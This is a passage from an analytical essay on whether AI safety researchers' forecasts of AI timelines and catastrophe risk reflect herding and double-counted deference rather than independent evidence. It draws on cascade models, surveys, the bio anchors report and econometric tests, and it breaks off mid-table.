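The cascade model depends on people seeing only each other's choices. AI safety researchers often publish probabilities, which reveal far more.

Suppose the people in the crop example each announce their probability that the crop is good. The first person has a favourable signal and says 70%. The second says 84% if his signal is also favourable and 50% if it is not, so the third can tell which signal he had. She adds her own evidence and announces a new probability, from which the fourth can work out her signal. No information is lost, and the estimates eventually approach the truth. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues argue more generally that cascades don't form when a small change in someone's belief always causes a small change in what they do.

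Rounding can bring the problem back. Suppose people can answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, and choose whichever is closest to their real estimate. The first person believes either 70% or 30%, depending on her signal, and says 50% in both cases. The second person learns nothing from her answer and also says 50%, as does everyone after him. Real forecasters round less crudely, but anyone who repeats the same round number after a small change of mind also withholds evidence from everyone else.

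Researchers also publish their reasons, so a reader can see when two researchers relied on the same benchmark score and count that score only once.

The cascade model works better for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to sign a public statement about extinction risk or leave a job to work on AI safety. Readers of the May 2023 statement could see who had signed it, but not how sure each signatory was or who had signed mainly because Hinton and Bengio had.

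### Counting the same evidence again

People who announce exact probabilities can still mislead each other if their listeners forget that those probabilities partly reflect what others said earlier. *Naïve herding in rich-information settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies what happens when people assume that everyone before them relied only on private information. Because later speakers had also listened to earlier ones, the early evidence gets counted many times.

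Suppose six researchers start from even odds on some claim and state in turn how likely they think it is. The first has evidence for the claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each of the other five has weaker evidence against it, with a ratio of 1.2.

| Researcher | Estimate if everyone counts each piece of evidence once | Estimate if everyone treats earlier estimates as independent |
|---|---|---|
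| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
| 4 | 46% | 71% |
| 5 | 42% | 86% |
| 6 | 38% | 97% |

The third researcher makes the first mistake by counting the first researcher's evidence twice, once in the 60% and again in the second researcher's 56%. The sixth researcher in effect counts that evidence 16 times and is almost certain of the claim, although five of the six had evidence against it.

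Eyster and Rabin find that people who assume everyone before them judged independently can become fully confident in a false belief, even when there is enough information that rational people would never settle on it. Listening to others can leave them worse off, on average, than relying only on their own information.

Avoiding double-counting sometimes means giving an earlier estimate negative weight. Suppose a respected researcher raises her estimate, and two colleagues then combine it with their own evidence. A fourth person who multiplies together the changes in both colleagues' odds counts her evidence twice, and has to divide by the change in her odds once to correct for this.

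In 2003, Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel described a related mistake they called persuasion bias. People who talk to each other repeatedly don't notice when they hear the same information again, so the best-connected person has too much influence.

In a hypothetical example, eleven equally well-informed people forecast when AGI will arrive. Ten of them talk only to the eleventh, and she talks to all ten. After each round of conversations, everyone adopts the average of their own forecast and the ones they have just heard. The forecasts converge on a single year. Her original forecast has a weight of 35% in that result and each of the others has about 6%, although she knew no more than they did.

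This is a plausible danger in AI safety, where people meet often, read the same forums and know one another's estimates. Publishing precise estimates isn't enough to remove it, because readers also need to know how much of each estimate came from other people.

### Agreeing in order to look competent

People may also change what they say to protect their reputation. In a model David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed in 1990, managers imitate one another because they want to appear capable. Banerjee explains that these managers are rewarded for convincing someone else that they are right, whereas the customers in his own restaurant example care only about eating well.

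Their model depends on the assumption that competent people tend to see the same thing, because they are all observing the same world, while incompetent people see random noise. Suppose half of all forecasters are competent and all receive the same signal, while the rest receive signals as random as a coin toss. An audience hears two forecasts that it believes are sincere. If they agree, the audience should raise its estimate of the chance that the second forecaster is competent from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it should lower that estimate to 33%.

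The audience makes this judgment before anyone knows which forecast is correct. A second forecaster who privately disagrees with the first can therefore improve her reputation by agreeing in public. This benefit shrinks once the audience suspects her of copying, but she may still look worse if she is wrong alone than if everyone made the same mistake.

Forecasts of AGI and catastrophe are especially prone to herding, because forecasters may wait decades to be proved right but will hear their colleagues' opinions within a week. Stating a precise probability doesn't prevent herding if the forecaster has already moved the number toward one that seems respectable.

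Reputation can also keep people quiet about an unusual view. Someone replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI or advised it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. Their stated reason was strategic, since they feared that others would see AI as important to get involved in but not as dangerous. Whatever the reason, people outside the room had less evidence that some well-informed insiders expected AI soon. If many others did the same, some of the later movement in public forecasts came from people saying what they already believed.

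### Whom people said they followed

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the researcher Sam Clarke surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk. Clarke asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own "inside view", meaning their independent impression, were each at least twice as common as any other answer.

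Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who was then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, came next. Respondents named each of them roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Clarke also grouped the answers, because some of these people had similar views based on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report on timelines formed one cluster around Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed another, and Kokotajlo was in a cluster of his own. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as their three choices might have thought they were drawing on three separate opinions, when much of the reasoning was the same.

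Clarke had expected less variety in the names and more weight on Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys. But Clarke also suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to people in the main clusters. If so, there was more deference than the answers show.

Two months before the survey, Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Anyone who simply used her median as their own would have shortened their timeline by ten years without seeing anything new about AI. Clarke didn't ask how many respondents had done this, or how much weight they gave to each person they named.

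The sample is also unlikely to represent forum users, let alone AI safety researchers, because anyone who saw the announcement could take part. People who had thought hard about timelines may have been keener to respond. Some may also have exaggerated their independence, since users of these forums admire having an inside view. One reader suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to.

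A respondent who had probably ticked "inside view" later doubted that answer. The view had felt independent but was largely made up of disagreement with other people's methods, a rather unprincipled mixture of their forecasts, and intuitions picked up from friends. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced the respondent, who would have given their methods less weight if seeing them for the first time. Clarke acknowledged that it was unclear how thoroughly people must check someone else's argument before their impression counts as independent, so two people with the same history could have answered differently.

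Before publishing the results, Clarke had warned about the problem in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's timelines as independent, even though everything they knew might come from about ten people. Hearing the same answer repeatedly could lead the community to believe it had largely settled the question. Small groups whose members mostly talked to each other might also converge for no good reason.

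The figure of ten was an illustration, and the survey can't confirm it. Two of the most common sources were Cotra and the respondents themselves, but nobody traced where the respondents' own views came from. Clarke proposed that people say whom they are following and how. For example, someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model and got 2030, but didn't check most of its assumptions.

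### One forecaster's reasons

Matthew Barnett did roughly what Clarke recommended. In December 2022 he published *Updating my AI timelines*, a list of six reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner:

1. Language models had turned out to be better at long chains of reasoning than he had expected.
2. He had built a model of timelines, and its median was 2037.
3. He had thought more about how AI could speed up AI research.
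4. He had underestimated how much larger models improve, and how soon companies might spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training one.
5. Almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines, apart from people who already expected AI within 5 to 15 years and a few others, such as the economist Robin Hanson.
6. He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

His overall median was about 2047, after allowing for regulation, unrelated disasters and a 15% chance that the whole way of thinking was wrong.

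Only the fifth of Barnett's reasons is deference, and he thought he should still revise substantially after adjusting for the bandwagon effect. He doesn't say how large that adjustment was, and it would be very hard to calculate, because he would have needed to know which of the others had seen evidence that he had not. If they had shortened their timelines because of ChatGPT and the success of larger models, his first and fourth reasons already covered much of what they knew.

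Barnett's reputation probably gave him a reason to resist shortening his timelines. In April 2022 he had publicly offered to bet against people with short timelines, and he felt that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". Changing his mind meant admitting he had been wrong, but he conceded the bet in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. He could have avoided some embarrassment by waiting longer, so his revision looks mostly like a response to evidence and partly like deference.

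### A single report behind many forecasts

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors" or "bio anchors", influenced even people who disagreed with its conclusion. It estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take, using comparisons with biology such as the computing power of a human brain. It then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Its median estimate was about 2050.

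Other forecasters could keep the method and change the numbers. Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced the values he thought were wrong and got a median of about 2030. He says working with the model changed his intuitions, and he regards his later forecasts as building on it. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended the model in 2023 to include AI that speeds up AI research.

Alexander (2026) argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's report got most things right but made one very serious mistake. Cotra predicted spending on AI and the falling price of computation fairly well. But she assumed that algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result, would be about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

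Because of this and some smaller errors, effective computing power (the amount of computation, adjusted for better methods) grew 3.6-fold each year in her model, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A millionfold increase takes nearly eleven years at the lower rate and less than six at the higher one. When John Crox put newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's version in 2025, the forecast for AGI moved to 2030.

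Everyone who accepted Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress made the same mistake. Ten people using her spreadsheet could have disagreed about every biological comparison, and this shared estimate could still have made all their forecasts too late.

### Whether social pressure shaped the 2050 median

In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people who knew Open Philanthropy to challenge his account of its history. He believed that it had accepted badly reasoned views, including AGI in about 30 years and a low risk of ruin, based its funding on them, and promoted them over better ones. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's timelines and Carlsmith's 5% estimate of catastrophe were typical of the views they would use to decide whether to fund MIRI.

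Yudkowsky blames the people who choose and reward forecasters more than he blames Cotra, and he doesn't accuse her of dishonesty. An organisation can get a comfortable answer from a sincere researcher by picking someone who already finds that answer reasonable.

One critic pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction that opinion around them was moving. Cotra attributed her revision mainly to further thought and conversation, but it isn't obvious why more thinking would move her in the same direction as prevailing opinion. The critic suspected that if Cotra had started with a better figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep her forecast date respectable.

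Alexander considered this possibility but found it less convincing after looking at the details. Only one study of algorithmic progress was really usable when Cotra wrote, so she had little room to choose a convenient figure. The critic replied that her 2022 revision contained about five separate changes, which shows that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date.

In the study Cotra used, the computation needed to match an old image-recognition program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She reduced this to about 30% because she expected slower progress on harder and less well-defined tasks. This was a judgment, and she said others might prefer to adjust it the other way. But even 68% was far below the actual 200%. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment explains only about a third of the error, and the study explains the rest. Social pressure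 could have influenced her adjustment, but it can't explain why the best available study was so misleading.

Several people familiar with Open Philanthropy also replied to Yudkowsky. One agreed that if the organisation had to have a single view in 2020, it would have been a median of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin, but denied that it had set out to promote those beliefs. While working at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, this person had asked one of the funder's employees for an opinion. The employee had refused to give one, so that grantees wouldn't shape their views to match.

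Others said that the organisation had acted on much shorter timelines than its median estimate. The person who oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022 had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, and had spent considerable time planning for it to arrive within 10, 5 or even 3 years. This person now puts the chance by about 2031 at more than 50%, and concedes that the old timelines may count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

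Davidson's report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but someone who had helped build its model said that the report was nearly ready before ChatGPT's release, and that the model's basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. This account counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy waited until short timelines were acceptable, which the publication date could suggest.

Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters working for the organisation had sensed what it wanted to hear. Someone pointed out in reply that the superforecasters had been far more sceptical than their funder. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra had predicted in her report that there would be runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that organisations like to reward disagreement in a safe direction, and noted that Open Philanthropy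 had held a contest for essays challenging its views and given the prizes to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. But he accepted that the superforecasters might have been honest and wrong.

The replies weaken the claim that Open Philanthropy imposed a late date on the field. They don't rule out subtler pressure, because people who adjust their views to fit in often don't notice. Most of the replies came from people with some connection to the organisation, describing events from several years earlier. Even the person who denied any promotion thought that some communities had deferred heavily to the organisation, mainly because they respected its researchers' judgment. The same person thought that Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him just as much, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

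### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to someone better informed usually makes a person more accurate. Suppose an engineer's own forecast of when AGI will arrive is typically off by 20 years, a specialist's is typically off by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average of the two gives the specialist's forecast 80% of the weight and is typically off by about 9 years. Using it would make the engineer much more accurate and the specialist slightly more accurate.

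Most people also can't investigate everything. A biologist deciding whether to move into AI safety has good reason to ask what informed people think and spend the time saved on something else. In the crop example, every person in the cascade was right to follow the others, because doing so reduced their chance of a mistake from 30% to 25%.

If the engineer announces only the combined forecast, a later listener who has also heard from the specialist will count the specialist's opinion twice. The listener would have learned more from the engineer's independent impression, even though it is less accurate.

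For this reason, a group can benefit from members who trust themselves too much. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a second person who slightly overrates her own signal, and so follows it when the evidence is evenly balanced instead of tossing a coin. If everyone in her position did this in the crop example, they would be no worse off, and the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from about 25% to 16%. Clarke similarly wondered whether the forums benefited from having so many people who formed their own views on timelines.

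Forecasters can get most of this benefit without overconfidence by giving both their independent impression and their all-things-considered estimate, as Hinton did. One forum writer gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. He usually states probabilities closer to his independent view to avoid starting a cascade of deference. His median would be somewhat later if he included other people's views, but he finds it hard to separate the two completely because he formed his own view by talking to many people.

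## Tests that separate shared evidence from herding

When people in a group behave alike, they may be influencing one another or responding separately to the same circumstances. The economist Manski named the difficulty of telling which is happening the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Watching more people in front of more mirrors wouldn't help, because the observer needs some knowledge of optics.

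A simple model shows how it applies to timelines. Suppose each researcher's forecast shifts by the amount that their own reading of a release warrants, plus a fraction *b* of the group's average shift:

individual shift = own reading + *b* × average shift

Averaging over the whole group gives

average shift = average own reading / (1 − *b*)

The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If researchers ignored each other, *b* is zero and their own readings of the evidence account for all 13 years. If *b* is 0.5, their own readings account for only 6.5 years and mutual influence doubles that. The average shift is the same in both cases, and so are the differences between individuals, because influence adds the same number of years to everyone's shift. Surveying more researchers would therefore not distinguish the two cases.

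Manski recommends starting with what the data show without any assumptions, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting the range of answers that remains. If we assume only that *b* lies between 0 and 0.5, researchers' own readings account for 6.5 to 13 of the years. If we assume *b* is at most 0.2, the range narrows to 10.4 to 13 years, but fewer people will accept that assumption.

Separating influence from shared evidence requires an outside event that gives some people new information and reaches others only through them. *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) restates Manski's conclusion in these terms: without such outside variation, data on a group can't reveal how its members respond to each other. Suppose OpenAI had picked the early testers of GPT-4 at random. If the testers' colleagues had then shortened their timelines by three years before the release, while researchers who knew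 no testers shortened theirs by one, the two-year difference would measure the testers' influence on their colleagues.

The analyst also has to know who listens to whom. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), Manski found that inference is impossible without this information, and hard even with it if people's choice of whom to follow depends entirely on their circumstances or is unrelated to them. If the people who follow Ajeya Cotra are also the only people who study language models closely, the analyst can't separate her influence from the models' influence. If people choose whom to follow at random, every group of followers has about the same average estimate, so the analyst has no differences between groups to study. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), a review of methods, notes that even with a simple linear model, the assumptions needed to measure influence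 are unrealistic in many settings.

A month before ChatGPT's release, Clarke's survey of forum users recorded whom they deferred to on timelines. This is the right kind of information for detecting herding, but nobody appears to have linked those answers to how the same people later revised their estimates.

### The order in which people moved

If researchers respond only to evidence, each should revise their estimate when they see it. People with early access to a model should revise first, and everyone else should revise when the company publishes its results. If researchers copy each other, revisions should cluster after a respected person announces a new estimate, even in weeks without a release. Testing this would require estimates from the same named people every week or so through 2022 and 2023.

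The record has only a few dates. Metaculus users began to shorten their timelines months before Cotra's revision became public, so her announcement can't have prompted them, although she may well have discussed her change of mind earlier.

The rest of the order fits both explanations. Machine-learning authors revised their estimates after people who follow the subject closely, as we would expect whether the closest observers see the evidence first or everyone else follows their lead. The people with the best information on AI timelines also tend to have the most followers, and Manski found influence hardest to detect in that situation.

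Early access to GPT-4 could have helped separate shared evidence from herding. If only evidence matters, the outside experts who tested the model for OpenAI should have changed their estimates while using it and hardly at all on release day, when everyone else's changed. If influence matters too, the testers' close colleagues should have started changing their estimates before the release, even though they had seen none of the evidence.

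Nobody appears to have published dated estimates from the testers or their colleagues, so the comparison isn't possible now. Asking them today would be less reliable, because people tend to remember their past beliefs as close to their current ones. OpenAI also chose testers for their expertise, so the testers' colleagues were probably better informed than the average researcher and might have changed their estimates early anyway.

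A release can simply prompt someone to revisit a neglected forecast, as Daniel Kokotajlo described, and they may then change it partly because of other people's opinions. A revision on release day therefore doesn't prove that they were responding to evidence.

### Whether larger surprises led to larger moves

In June 2022, an AI model's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, greatly surprised forecasters but attracted little attention. ChatGPT drew an enormous audience that November, but specialists learned little from it about what AI could do. A researcher who responds to evidence should therefore have changed their risk estimate more in June, while one who responds to the people around them should have changed it more in the months after November, when everyone was talking about AI.

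To run this test properly, analysts need a measure of surprise that doesn't depend on how people reacted. They can compare each result with forecasts made in advance, because the further a result falls from the forecast, the more there was to learn. They also need risk estimates from shortly before and after each release.

Metaculus users changed their forecasts more in line with the evidence. According to Alexander, their forecast for weak AGI moved much more around the time of PaLM than after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The machine-learning authors' date for HLMI, by contrast, had hardly changed by the summer of 2022 and moved only afterwards, when scores on MATH and MMLU rose about as fast as Jacob Steinhardt expected.

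Although that looks like a response to publicity, ChatGPT was new evidence for authors who had never tried a language model, and the publicity only led them to try it. The test works only if we know what each person had already seen, which Grace and colleagues didn't ask.

Another test is to compare how far forecasts moved on different questions. The releases were evidence about particular abilities, so a person reasoning from them might be expected to revise forecasts for specific tasks and, as a result, the forecast for HLMI. Instead, the 32 task forecasts moved one year on average, while the HLMI forecast moved thirteen. This mismatch is some evidence of influence, because respondents could have picked up a date for HLMI from colleagues or the news, but hardly anyone publishes opinions about when robots will do tasks such as folding laundry.

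But researchers may instead have drawn a general lesson from the releases without applying it to laundry. Most of the tasks whose estimates clearly moved also involved language, and there is no obvious reason why general talk about AI would affect those estimates in particular.

### Whether the spread narrowed

People who adjust their estimates toward the group's average end up closer together. If everyone moves a quarter of the way to the average, the standard deviation falls by a quarter. A shift of that size would have reduced the standard deviation of the AI Impacts answers about extinction from AI advances from 22.1 points in 2022 to 16.6. Instead, it rose slightly, to 23 points in 2023, while the averages barely changed. On the question about loss of control, the standard deviation went from 26.2 to 26.

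In 2022, only 149 people answered the question about AI advances, so the standard deviation of their answers is uncertain by three or four points. By a rough calculation, the true standard deviation could have fallen by about three points, which would mean that everyone moved about a seventh of the way toward the average. The surveys are therefore evidence against strong herding toward the middle in those fourteen months, but they can't rule out mild herding.

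They also couldn't have detected herding that happened before the summer of 2022, or the kind in the model above, where each person adds the same share of the group's shift to their own. That kind moves the whole group without bringing its members' estimates closer together. The average risk estimate also hardly changed, so there was no joint rise on this question to explain. HLMI would be the better case, but its narrower band in 2023 reflects only the larger sample.

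A spread that doesn't narrow is also weak evidence that people were thinking independently. Shared evidence can push estimates apart when people start from different places or interpret it differently. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied three decades of professional forecasts for nine currencies against the US dollar. Disagreement among the forecasters rose sharply during the 2008 financial crisis, and forecasts for the pound spread out around the 2016 Brexit referendum, even though the forecasters had all seen the same events.

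Respondents can only herd toward what they think others believe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI's timing, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Most evidently didn't mind holding a view they considered unusual. These answers don't measure influence, since a person can move a long way toward the group and still disagree with it.

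The Forecasting Research Institute's project in the spring of 2023 gives a better idea of how readily people yield to others' views. Over two months of discussion, the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups' average risk estimates narrowed by only about a sixth, partly because of political news. But the participants had come to argue with opponents, and friends and respected colleagues may influence people much more.

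Economists have a more elaborate test. In theory, the spread of forecasts should shrink as more forecasters join if they want to stay close to each other, and grow if they want to stand out. *Do financial analysts herd?* applies this test to analysts' forecasts of company earnings and finds strong evidence of herding. The test can't be used on the AI Impacts surveys, even though the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the one before, because the theory applies to forecasters who compete with each other in public, and the survey respondents were not doing that.

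Metaculus would be a better place to test the theory, because users can see the crowd's forecast before they enter their own. But a dramatic release attracts new users and changes people's minds at the same time. An analyst would need to find times when the number of forecasters changed for a reason unrelated to the release.

### Anonymous and public answers

Comparing signed and anonymous estimates can help show whether reputation affects what researchers report, because a researcher worried about looking foolish has no reason to adjust an answer that nobody can trace. The two sets should match if people state what they believe, but the signed estimates should lie closer to whatever figure seems respectable if reputation matters.

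The obvious experiment is to put the same question to two random groups and tell one of them that its answers will be published with names. With a standard deviation of about 22 points, an experimenter needs roughly 300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference between the averages. The total of roughly 600 is more than four times the number of people Clarke and colleagues wrote to when they surveyed the field in 2020. Asking each person both ways would take far fewer people, but anyone who remembered their first answer would probably repeat it.

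Nobody appears to have run such an experiment in 2022 or 2023. The closest substitute is to compare the alarmed public warnings with the AI Impacts surveys, where averages stayed flat and Grace and colleagues reported answers without names. The warnings and the survey answers came mostly from different people, and journalists have little reason to quote someone whose estimate is still 5%, so the contrast does not show that researchers expressed more alarm in public than they felt.

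The limited evidence that private and public views differed points the other way, and comes from before the releases. The confidential talk in 2018 suggests that some insiders kept quiet about short timelines. If many such people spoke up after ChatGPT, they would seem to have suddenly changed their minds, and possibly to be herding, when it would be closer to the truth to say they had stopped herding.

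Even a perfect experiment comparing named and anonymous estimates would detect only concern for reputation, because a researcher who has sincerely adopted a colleague's estimate will give it in both cases.

### Whether revisions predict later errors

Deferring to others can make people more accurate, so we have to compare researchers' forecasts with what happened to find out whether they gave other people's estimates too much weight.

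By the no-drift rule, a forecaster who uses information well leaves no pattern for others to exploit. Knowing that she has just raised her forecast shouldn't help anyone guess whether it will prove too high or too low. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, built a test on this idea. They take a group's average forecast of some quantity at two dates, wait for the outcome, and fit a straight line over many such cases:

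outcome − new forecast = *c* + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast)

If *β* is zero, the group moved by the right amount on average. If it is positive, the group didn't move far enough, so after an upward revision the outcome tends to be higher than the new estimate. If it is negative, the group moved too far.

Suppose a group forecasts AI scores on four tests, revises its forecasts after a new release, and then learns the results.

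| Test | Old forecast | New forecast | Outcome | Revision | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 42 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 50 | 54 | 55 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 58 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 48 | 54 | 8 | 6 |

The best-fitting line has a *β* of about 0.9. In the simplest case, where the group always moves a fraction *G* of the way it should, *β* equals (1 − *G*)/*G*. Here *G* is about 0.52, so the group moved roughly half as far as the evidence warranted.

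Herding can make *β* positive, if forecasters cling to an old consensus and move too little, or negative, if they count the same evidence several times and move too far. But *β* can also be positive without any herding. If each person sees a different, imperfect piece of evidence, each is right to revise cautiously, and their average moves less than all the evidence together would justify. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found signs of slow updating throughout their data on professional forecasters in the United States and elsewhere, and attributed them to this sort of friction in how information reaches people.

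Running the regression on each person's own forecasts avoids this difficulty. A forecaster's revisions shouldn't predict her own errors, even if she has seen little of the evidence.

#### A statistic designed to detect herding

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, look instead at which side of the consensus each forecast lies. Suppose the consensus for a test score is 50, and a forecaster privately thinks the result is as likely to be above 70 as below it. Not wanting to stand out, she publishes 60. The result will then be higher than her published forecast more than half the time. In the same way, someone who privately expects 30 and publishes 40 will usually turn out too high. The statistic is

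*S* = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that exceed the outcome + share of forecasts below the consensus that fall short of it)

Honest forecasts give an *S* of about 0.5. Herding lowers it, and anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus, raises it. If 20 forecasts lie above the consensus and 8 of them exceed the outcome, while 20 others lie below the consensus and 6 of them fall below the outcome, *S* is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3), or 0.35, which suggests herding.

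*S* is useful for AI forecasts mainly because a surprise shared by everyone largely cancels out. If AI progress is faster than almost anyone expected, perhaps only 4 of the 20 high forecasts exceed the outcome, but 16 of the 20 low ones fall short. *S* is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5, so the common error doesn't show up as herding. Bernhardt and colleagues designed the statistic to cope with common shocks and with forecasters who share information.

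The test doesn't work when the outcome lies beyond every forecast. Then none of the high forecasts exceeds the outcome and all of the low ones fall short, so *S* is exactly 0.5 whether or not anyone herded. The MATH score of June 2022 came close to this, as did many of the milestones in the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

Two tests for herding among currency forecasters gave very different results on the same data. Allayioti and Garratt found an *S* above 0.5, which indicates the opposite of herding, for about 77% of forecasters. The other test checks whether forecasters who were above the consensus later revised downward, and those below it upward. It indicated herding in nearly nine cases out of ten when the researchers assumed that forecasters could see the current consensus, but in fewer than half when they assumed that forecasters could see only an older one.

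Noise can look like herding. A forecaster who happens to give an unusually high number will probably give a more ordinary one next time, and so appear to have moved toward the group. Anyone testing AI researchers for herding also has to decide which consensus the researchers were watching. It might be the Metaculus median, the last AI Impacts survey, Cotra's date, or the opinions of their immediate colleagues.

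#### What outcomes exist for AI forecasts

Neither test can be run on catastrophe probabilities or HLMI dates from 2022 and 2023, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. There are a few outcomes for forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and the results are mixed. The superforecasters repeatedly underestimated the scores, which suggests that they had revised their forecasts too little, but Steinhardt's revised forecasts were about right.

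More recently, some of the people with the shortest timelines erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, included predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* concludes that actual progress that year ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. These forecasts come from different people answering different questions, so they can't sensibly be combined in one regression. Still, errors in both directions make it doubtful that everyone interested in AI shares a single bias toward moving too slowly or too fast.

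### Forecasts before and after o3

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 allowed a cleaner comparison because AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had a forecasting survey open at the time. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people gave usable answers to the survey between 30 November and 20 January, some before the announcement and some after it.

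One question concerned FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. Respondents forecast the best AI score at the end of 2025. When the survey opened the record was 2%, and o3 raised it to about 24%. (That figure is Binksmith and colleagues' own estimate, because the cost of running o3 was uncertain.)

The median forecast from before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had already passed the score that the typical respondent expected a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a median of 40% for the whole survey. A group's median always lies between the medians of its two parts, so the median after the announcement must have been at least 40%. The typical forecast rose by more than 16 percentage points within a few weeks.

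| Test | Record before o3 | Record after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |

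This is good evidence that one announcement can move many forecasts at once. The timing is much more precise than in any of the evidence from 2022 and 2023, and the response was large on the question where the record had jumped twelvefold. The RE-Bench answers are harder to interpret because the record there hardly changed, yet Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts made after the announcement were generally higher too. Respondents may have reasoned that a model so much better at mathematics would soon be better at engineering, or the general excitement may have influenced them.

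The main weakness of the comparison is that different people answered before and after the o3 announcement. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and social media, and several well-known researchers, including Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their own forecasts publicly. Some of their followers may have taken the survey because they saw those forecasts, and answered with them in mind. If many of these followers responded after the announcement, the rise would reflect deference and a change of respondents as well as o3's results.

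Epoch AI notes that the survey's organisers also updated the reference scores on the form several weeks after the survey opened. Someone who had never heard of o3 could have given a higher forecast simply because the form now listed higher scores.

The outcomes give some reassurance that the respondents were not mainly repeating one another's excitement, which should have made their forecasts consistently too high. The typical forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for Cybench and OSWorld. Respondents also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Copying the well-known respondents probably improved a forecast, since Cotra finished third out of the 421 and Wildeford fourteenth.

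These results may not carry over to most AI researchers. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In both respects, their views are much closer to those of the AI safety community than the views of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys are. But the respondents were forecasting test scores a year ahead, and people may rely on each other far more when they estimate risks such as extinction, for which no score is ever published.

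### A panel that answered twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts questions about AI to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It began in June 2025, so it doesn't cover the earlier releases, but it's the kind of matched panel that was missing in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results when the organisers repeated a summer 2025 question in April and May 2026.

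Participants rated the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Participants assigned a probability to each level, which gives each person an expected level.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised theirs by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

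| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
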